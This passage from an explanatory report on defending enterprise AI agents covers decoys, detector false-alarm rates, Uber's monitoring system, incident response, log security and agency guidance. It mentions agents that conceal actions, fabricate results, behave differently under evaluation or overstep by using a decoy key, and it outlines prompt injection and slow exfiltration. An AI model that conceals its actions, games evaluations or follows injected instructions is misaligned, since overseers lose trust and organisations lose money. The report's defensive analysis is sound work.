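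*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested decoys against small AI models acting as intruders. In two exploratory runs, the intruder ignored decoys placed beside a real leaked key and used the real key. Ghifiardi then ran a different small model in 20 sessions under each of three conditions. With the leak in place, the intruder stole the records every time. Closing the leak stopped every theft, and so did replacing the leaked key with a decoy. The decoy therefore prevented no more thefts than closing the leak, but it also identified the intruder in 19 of its 20 sessions.

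In a separate test, a legitimate agent found the decoy key, used it instead of the correct key it already had, and lost its access. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes fake tools with names such as "admin_shell" and treats any call to one as certain proof of an attack. The test casts doubt on that claim, because a legitimate agent may also try a fake tool that looks useful.

Checks that examine one message at a time can miss a slow leak. In an example from Chauhan and Revankar, an attacker extracts a password one character per turn. Their experimental monitor estimates the total leaked over the whole conversation, and it caught attacks that single-turn checks missed. They tested it on only 50 artificial conversations.

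### Ten attacks in 100,000 runs

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a large organisation's agents make 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal runs. Each day it produces

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alerts and

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

If a monitor checks 100,000 events a day, about ten of them attacks, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, only about one alert in 100 is real. Checking all the alerts at five minutes each takes about 84 hours a day, the work of more than ten people. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Many input filters do worse than 1%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) found false-alarm rates from zero to over 90% on harmless tool results.

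Sorting alerts by how much harm the run could do makes the work manageable. Suppose 5% of runs can move money, change payment details or send data outside the organization, and nine of the ten attacks occur in these runs because attackers can profit from them.

| | Runs that could cause a large loss | All other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per day | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Attacks | 9 | 1 |
| True alerts | 8.9 | 1.0 |
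| False alarms | 50 | 950 |
| Chance that an alert is real | 15% | 0.1% |

Analysts who check only the first group review 59 alerts a day, which takes about five hours, and still see nearly nine of the ten attacks. They can also rank alerts by the probability of an attack multiplied by the value of the payment. At a 15% probability, an alert on a $20,000 payment represents an expected loss of $3,000, while one on a $200 payment represents $30. For the second group, software could stop and restart the flagged run, and analysts could check a sample.

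The saving depends on putting each run in the right group. A run that only edits a supplier's phone number belongs in the first group, because clerks rely on that number to confirm changes to bank details. A run that saves a note for other agents to read also belongs there.

### How detectors performed in 2026

Abbasi and colleagues measured the base-rate problem on simulated agent runs. One of their simpler detectors had a 0.879 probability of ranking a random attacked run above a random normal one, a common measure of accuracy. If 2% of runs were attacks, it would still raise 12.2 false alarms for every true alert. In the example above, it would raise about 19,000 false alarms a day and catch seven or eight of the ten attacks.

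The kind of harmless run used in testing mattered almost as much. The same detector wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary runs but 39% of harmless runs designed to resemble attacks. A company whose suppliers often change banks could therefore see a higher rate of false alarms than in a test on routine invoices.

High scores also failed to carry over to new data. When Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt *DriftNet*'s design, their version was nearly perfect on the simulated runs it had trained on, but no better than chance on the AgentDojo benchmark. The same was true of every other detector they trained this way, partly because the detectors had learned quirks of how each benchmark's text was written.

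AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did better on AgentDojo without any such training. It shows an LLM the user's request and the agent's actions, and asks whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. But with an open model and a 2% attack rate, only about one alert in ten would indicate a real attack. Like the reviewing models described earlier, it would also have no user request to compare actions with in accounts payable.

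The best evidence from real use comes from Uber. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has monitored the company's AI agents, mainly coding assistants on employees' laptops, for more than ten months and now covers over 10,000 sessions a day. A first check that takes little compute dismisses clearly harmless sessions. A second model then investigates the rest and can look up company policy, known attacks and the source code of the tools involved.

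Analysts judged 34% of the system's alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false alarms. The other 17% were correct but harmless, mostly because Uber's own security testers had caused them. The 34% is far better than one in 100, partly because the most common real problem was passwords and keys shared outside the company, which happens much more often than an attack. Analysts labelled only sessions that raised an alert, so the percentages don't measure how many attacks the system missed.

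Li and colleagues' benchmark does measure missed attacks. The system caught 28 of 42 attacks (67%), but only one of the five that abused permissions, the type most like the injected invoice. It flagged none of 260 harmless tasks, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1.1%, or more than 100 false alarms in 10,000 sessions. Sending every task to the second model raised the overall catch rate to about 80%, but caused two false alarms and cost 29% more.

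### What has to happen after an alert

Uber's system collects its records once an hour, and Li and colleagues found that the password or key had often left the company by the time an alert appeared. They added software that checks prompts for such secrets and blocks them before they are sent. Of the 212 suspected secrets it flagged, 206 were real. An hourly check might be quick enough for an invoice due in 30 days, but it would have been too slow at Binance, where the thieves emptied five wallets in four minutes.

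| Response | At the invented company | How long it can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the run | Hold its unsent emails and unpaid invoices | Seconds for an email, or until the bank's cut-off time for a payment |
| Revoke tokens | Cancel the agent's tokens | Minutes, if an attacker may have a copy |
| Save the evidence | Copy the prompts, logs and the agent's memory | Until just before anyone deletes or restarts anything |
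| Isolate the injected text | Stop agents reading the email and any copies of it | Until the workflow restarts |
| Reverse the actions | Restore the old account number and ask the bank to recall payments | Until the next payment to that supplier for the record, but no time at all for a recall |
| Notify those affected | Phone the supplier, and anyone whose data left | Hours, unless a law or contract sets a deadline |

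Software can take the first two steps without waiting for a person. In Ghifiardi's cloud test, an intruder who logged in to a decoy service lost access to the real data within 303 milliseconds, while a legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests. That was a single measurement on a small test system. Revoking access doesn't cancel a payment that the bank has already received, and it stops every agent that shares the account.

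Automatic responses should be narrow and easy to undo, because many alerts will be false. Holding 59 suspicious runs for a few hours would inconvenience hardly anyone. Shutting down the whole workflow at every alert would stop the company paying its bills, and an attacker could trigger a shutdown by sending obviously malicious invoices. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that may isolate an email or end a session by itself, but needs a person's permission to wipe data or destroy a credential. Somebody also has to be able to restore access. In the *Beyond Zero* (2026) design, a user can lift some restrictions by passing an identity check, and the security team lifts others, perhaps after interviewing the user and their manager.

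Deleting the malicious email too early can destroy the evidence. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating harmful stored content, recording what came from it, and only then deleting it. The agent may have summarised the email in a supplier's notes or saved part of it in memory. A search for the original wording won't find a paraphrase, so the company needs the log of which later steps used the text.

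To reverse the change, the investigator also has to restore the field, list every payment made to the false account, and check what else run 5127 altered. If the run also replaced the supplier's telephone number, a clerk who phones to report the fraud will reach the attacker. The clerk should use a number recorded before 3 March.

Before the workflow restarts, the company has to close the route the attack used, or the next invoice may trigger the same attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends turning each incident into a permanent test and rehearsing the response in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to make sure they can interrupt agents and, where necessary, reverse the agents' actions.

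### The log is also a target

A log of everything the model reads is a second copy of the company's invoices, contracts and emails, often including bank details and sometimes passwords. The thieves in the Drift breach searched stolen support cases for that kind of material. A detailed log can also reveal how individual employees work, and people who had no access to the original documents may be able to read it.

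Uber automatically removes passwords and keys from its logs where possible, lets only security staff read the logs, and keeps them for 13 months. Keeping logs for less time leaves less for a thief to steal, but they may be deleted before anyone discovers a fraud. The company in the example learned of the fraud two weeks after the injection, and a supplier that bills quarterly might not notice for months.

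*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing hashes, short codes computed from the data, in place of the data itself. A hash can confirm that a saved email is the one the model read, but nobody can search it for an account number, so the third step of the trace would fail unless the company kept the email elsewhere. Hashing without a secret key also gives short values little protection, because a computer can quickly hash all 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers and find the match. A better compromise may be to encrypt the full text, give the key to two or three investigators, and let everyone else see only the tool calls.

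Full logs are also large and repetitive, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that this can make useful signals hard to find. They advise denying agents write access to logs, since a deceived agent could otherwise erase the evidence. Ghifiardi's system links each entry to the previous one with a hash, so editing an entry breaks the chain. Someone able to replace the whole log could recompute every link, so the company would need to keep a copy that neither the agent nor its administrators can change.

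Using an LLM to read the logs creates another risk, because the logs contain text written by the attacker. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may try to influence their detector's models. The model that investigates email 8841 should therefore have no tools that can change records, close alerts or send messages.

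## What do security agencies advise, and what do organisations do?

Many of the controls described so far, such as narrow permissions, approval gates and protected logs, appear in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published on 1 May 2026. The six agencies behind it come from the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance, with two from the US and one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Most of their advice is about how to control agents, but they also say that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

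### Five kinds of risk and a limit on use

The agencies sort the risks into five kinds:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its work requires, or an attacker steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** an organisation sets the system up badly, for example by checking permissions only when the agent starts.
- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or follows an attacker's instructions.
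- **Structure:** a fault in one part spreads through the connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which agent or decision caused a result.

In the agencies' example of structural risk, a small flaw makes a group of agents keep replanning and handing tasks to each other until the system runs short of computing power. Some agents then make up results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious or misconfigured outside tool, whose instructions spread through the group and expose sensitive data. If the tool is only misconfigured, this can happen without an attacker.

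The agencies don't define "low-risk". The original accounts-payable agent at the invented company clearly isn't low-risk by the criteria they suggest for sorting an agent's actions, because it can make payments that nobody can reverse. An agent that only drafts payments might qualify, but it still reads contracts and prices, which many companies would consider sensitive.

The limit is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance, which explains how to approve high-stakes actions and notes that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence. The agencies may want to help organisations that have already gone further than the agencies advise. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or needs to be done at all.

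The agencies advise organisations that go ahead to start with little access and autonomy, add more as evaluations support it, and take it away after failures. The invented company could first let its agent suggest invoice amounts, then draft payments, and only later schedule payments that match an order. It would have to decide how much evidence it needs before each step. If the agent made no errors on 300 invoices, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), or 20 errors a month. Good results on honest invoices are also little evidence of how the agent would handle an attack, and the agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluations.

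A company that deploys AI gradually can lose control of it along the way. RTInsights' *How Shadow AI Becomes an Enterprise Security Risk* describes workflows that begin with read-only access to limited data and later gain access to financial records or permission to update another system. Each change may look reasonable, and an annual review is too infrequent to catch their combined effect. The company can guard against this by writing down the condition for each expansion of access before anyone requests it.

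The agencies advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security programmes, since AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks. Their appendix lists what organisations should have in place before they deploy an AI agent, including strong authentication, credentials that expire when a job ends, and a tested incident plan. The criminal cases of 2026 support this advice, because most of the known methods were familiar, such as using stolen credentials and exploiting unpatched software. But ordinary security doesn't solve prompt injection, and the agencies accept that rules designed for people don't always work for agents.

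### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list of ten risks for AI agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the risks and gives examples for six of them.

| Risk | What happens | Named example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak |
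| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent exceed its intended role | None |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons a component the agent uses while running | A GitHub tool |
| Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code | AutoGPT |
| Memory and context poisoning | False memories change later behaviour | Gemini |
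| Insecure communication between agents | Fake messages misdirect other agents | None |
| Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps | None |
| Exploitation of human trust | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve harm | None |
| Rogue agents | The agent conceals its actions or pursues its own course | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these risks are "not theoretical", which is too strong for some of them. EchoLeak, for example, was demonstrated by researchers and has not been linked to any known theft. The list is more useful for questioning a design than for judging which risks occur most often.

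OWASP and the Five Eyes agencies cover many of the same risks, but OWASP lists misleading a human approver as a separate entry, and the agencies have a separate category for accountability. OWASP also promotes "least agency", which goes beyond least privilege. Aikido, a security software company, explains it as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The invented company's redesigned workflow can still schedule payments, for example, but code decides when, and the model has almost no autonomy.

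### Standards and government rules

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European standard EN 304 223, sets out 13 principles for securing AI systems from design to disposal. It replaced an earlier specification, TS 104 223. None of its requirements is specific to agents, but several apply to them directly. An organisation must grant an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, keep an inventory of its assets and their connections, and log what the system and its users do. It must also rerun evaluations on any released model it plans to use, which matters for agents because a new version of a model can be easier to attack than the old one.

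NIST's work on agents is less complete. Its newer titles use "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with that term. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. Of the five planned guides, one covers single agents and another covers groups of agents, but by late October NIST had listed no draft of either. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, open for comment until 18 December.

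NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives ten practices, from preparing controls to notifying the government and sharing information publicly. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that break its operator's limits without instructions from the operator or an attacker. This would include an agent removing a safeguard on its own initiative but not an agent following an instruction planted in an invoice, so a company needs a broader definition for its own records.

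In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the government on digital investment, released a more specific document, the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. It requires agencies to make a person accountable for an agent's decisions and to maintain human oversight. Agencies must not go beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed that data quality, governance and security are fit for the agent's level of autonomy. DTA also recommends kill switches and ways to restore the last safe state.

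Two Australian agencies give different advice on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate wants agents kept to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but DTA (2026) expects benefits in high-volume government work, such as gathering data for compliance reviews, which could easily involve sensitive records. DTA also accepts a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which an agent runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene, whereas the Five Eyes agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions beforehand. DTA does ask for human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions, so the difference may be small for payments and larger for routine decisions.

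| Guidance | Intended users | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Organisations that build or use agents | None |
| OWASP list | Developers and security teams | None |
| ETSI standard | Developers and users of AI systems | None by itself, but a contract can require it |
| NIST's work on agents | Mainly US organisations | None |
| Australian addendum | Australian government agencies | DTA expects agencies to apply it, but companies have no duty to |

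Some of these documents are less binding than their wording may suggest. ETSI uses "shall" for its main requirements, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard, but that deadline did not apply to companies. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian standards body's entry for the document, lists no directive or regulation behind it. A company has to meet the requirements if it promises a customer that it will or claims to conform.

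The Australian addendum is harder to classify as mandatory or advisory. DTA calls it "best practice guidance" but also writes that agencies are "expected to apply" it, and some of its criteria use "must". IDM's *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework* reports that DTA "encouraged" agencies to begin using the parent standard. Interactive's *The Australian Government's AI technical standard* says the parent standard's "required" criteria come from legislation. An agency may therefore have a legal duty to do something the standard describes, even if the standard didn't create that duty.

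NIST's agent initiative also aims to produce voluntary guidelines, though National Law Review expects them to become standards in practice. Large customers could bring this about by refusing to buy from vendors that don't follow the guidelines.

All these bodies recommend some combination of restricted access, human oversight, monitoring and preparation for incidents. Their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent conclusions, because they draw on each other's work. The Five Eyes agencies recommend OWASP's risk lists, a NIST researcher sat on OWASP's review board, and ETSI cites earlier work by NIST, OWASP and several of the Five Eyes agencies. None of these bodies measures how much its recommendations reduce losses.

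### What surveys show about practice

Surveys suggest that many organisations have adopted agents faster than they have introduced controls for them. *Agentic AI Is Already in Your Business*, a blog post by the IT firm Cybercraft, cites Deloitte's 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise* report as finding that 69% of Australian organisations already use autonomous agents and only 22% think their governance can keep pace. If the 22% is a share of agent users only, about 15% of all the organisations use agents and are confident in their governance.

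These numbers may be unreliable, because Deloitte sells advice on AI and Cybercraft gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions. With 100 respondents, the margin of error on the 69% would be about nine percentage points, and with 1,000 it would be about three. How the respondents were chosen could affect the result far more. "Using agents" might mean a pilot with three employees or an agent that pays every invoice. Cybercraft also reports that only 12% of Australian organisations consider generative AI truly transformative for their operations, which suggests that much of this use is limited.

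Even the 22% measures only confidence, although Cybercraft's own headline presents it as the share that "have adequate governance". A confident organisation can be wrong, and another can be worried because its security team has looked carefully. The survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata mentioned earlier used a more concrete measure, and found that 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all systems. Strata sells identity software, so it also benefits from a low figure.

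Neither figure shows how many organisations keep an inventory of their agents, restrict the agents' permissions or have had an incident. Incident surveys would be especially hard to interpret, because a company with no logs may miss its incidents and report none, while one with good monitoring reports several. The answers would also depend on whether companies counted a wrong email, a blocked attack or only a confirmed loss as an incident.

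Direct observation is more reliable, though it covers less. The audit of the US General Services Administration and the Censys scan of n8n servers concern ordinary bots and workflow software, but they show that organisations neglect basic controls even where the advice is old. NIST describes similar habits with agents, based on public comments and discussions with industry. People give agents long-lived keys because that is the fastest way to get a project working, and they often leave the keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST doesn't estimate how many organisations do this.

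### Should sensitive processes wait?

The Five Eyes agencies favour safety over efficiency until standards and tests mature. They write that current evaluation results can change with small differences in wording and only partly represent real conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". The benchmark results described earlier support this view. Rates for a single model varied so widely that a company can't easily use such tests to establish that its agent is safe enough to move money. Binance's loosened permissions are another reason for caution, though nobody has shown that they caused the theft.

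The invented company loses fairly little by waiting, because one diverted payment could cancel years of savings from an unrestricted agent. A company with far more exceptions and a smaller possible loss could reasonably decide not to wait.

The argument against delay is that it drives employees to AI tools their employer hasn't approved, often called shadow AI. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* reports that roughly one in four organisations first responded to generative AI by banning it. DNV, which sells security services, argues that refusing to provide approved tools can create more danger than the ban was meant to prevent. RTInsights also expects bans to push AI use to where security staff can't see it. In Computing's *Shadow AI is already in your organisation* (2026), the AI governance adviser West McDonald says blocking AI apps is nearly impossible because there are so many.

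The Vercel breach shows how damaging an unapproved tool can be, but no published account suggests that a ban led the employee to connect it. The breach is at least as good an argument for controlling new connections as for faster adoption. DNV's figure for bans doesn't measure what employees did afterwards. Better evidence would compare unapproved use in similar companies with and without a ban.

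Bastiaensen (2026), in *The biggest AI security risk is doing nothing*, warns that AI without clear governance can damage a company's reputation. A company could act on this warning by setting rules rather than deploying an agent. ISACA describes a conflict inside companies between pressure for speed and the need for visibility and control.

Much of this disagreement disappears when the decision is specific. An employee who wants help writing emails can open a chatbot in a browser, and a ban may hide that use rather than stop it. But the employee can't normally let an unapproved agent pay suppliers, because an administrator controls the accounting program. The invented company could offer an approved assistant for drafts and summaries now and keep using fixed code for payments. The assistant would have to be easy to use. NIST similarly says that consumers will keep sharing passwords with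 agents unless the secure method is also the easy one.

Delay still carries a risk where staff handle sensitive information in browsers. A clerk with a backlog of contracts may paste them into a personal AI account, even if no agent can change a record. An approved tool reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it, so the company also needs to tell staff which information they may enter.

### First controls for a small firm

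A small firm can't follow every recommendation in these documents. Cybercraft advises smaller businesses to write down what an AI system may do before giving it access to email, finances or customer data. It also recommends reviewing the logs weekly, requiring approval for any new permissions and having a way to switch the system off quickly. The advice is sensible, but Cybercraft offers no evidence of how much it helps.

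Suppose a firm has 15 employees, no security specialist and two AI tools, one that drafts replies to customers and one that processes invoices. It could choose its first controls based on how much loss each one prevents per hour of staff time and whether it keeps working when everyone is busy. The times below are rough guesses.

| First control | Staff time | Why it comes early |
|---|---|---|
| List each AI tool, its connections and the person responsible | 3 hours | Nobody can restrict or disconnect a tool they don't know about |
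| Require an administrator's consent for new connections | 30 minutes | Employees can no longer grant broad access by themselves |
| Remove the agents' permission to send payments or change bank details | 1 hour | A deceived model can't directly divert money |
| Practise disconnecting each tool and revoking its tokens | 1 hour | Staff will know what to do during an attack |
| Check new connections and changes to supplier records | 15 minutes a week | Someone may notice fraud before the next payment |

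The first four take five and a half hours, and the weekly check adds 13 hours a year. If the firm can't keep up the check, the permission settings still work. A behavioural detector would be a poor early purchase, because nobody would have time to investigate its alerts. If the firm can't install security fixes promptly, it should prefer a hosted workflow platform, even though the vendor would then store the firm's tokens.

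The firm may not need the invoice agent. If it receives 40 invoices a month and an employee spends five minutes on each, the work takes 40 hours a year. An agent that halved this would save 20 hours, and operating the controls could take much of that time.
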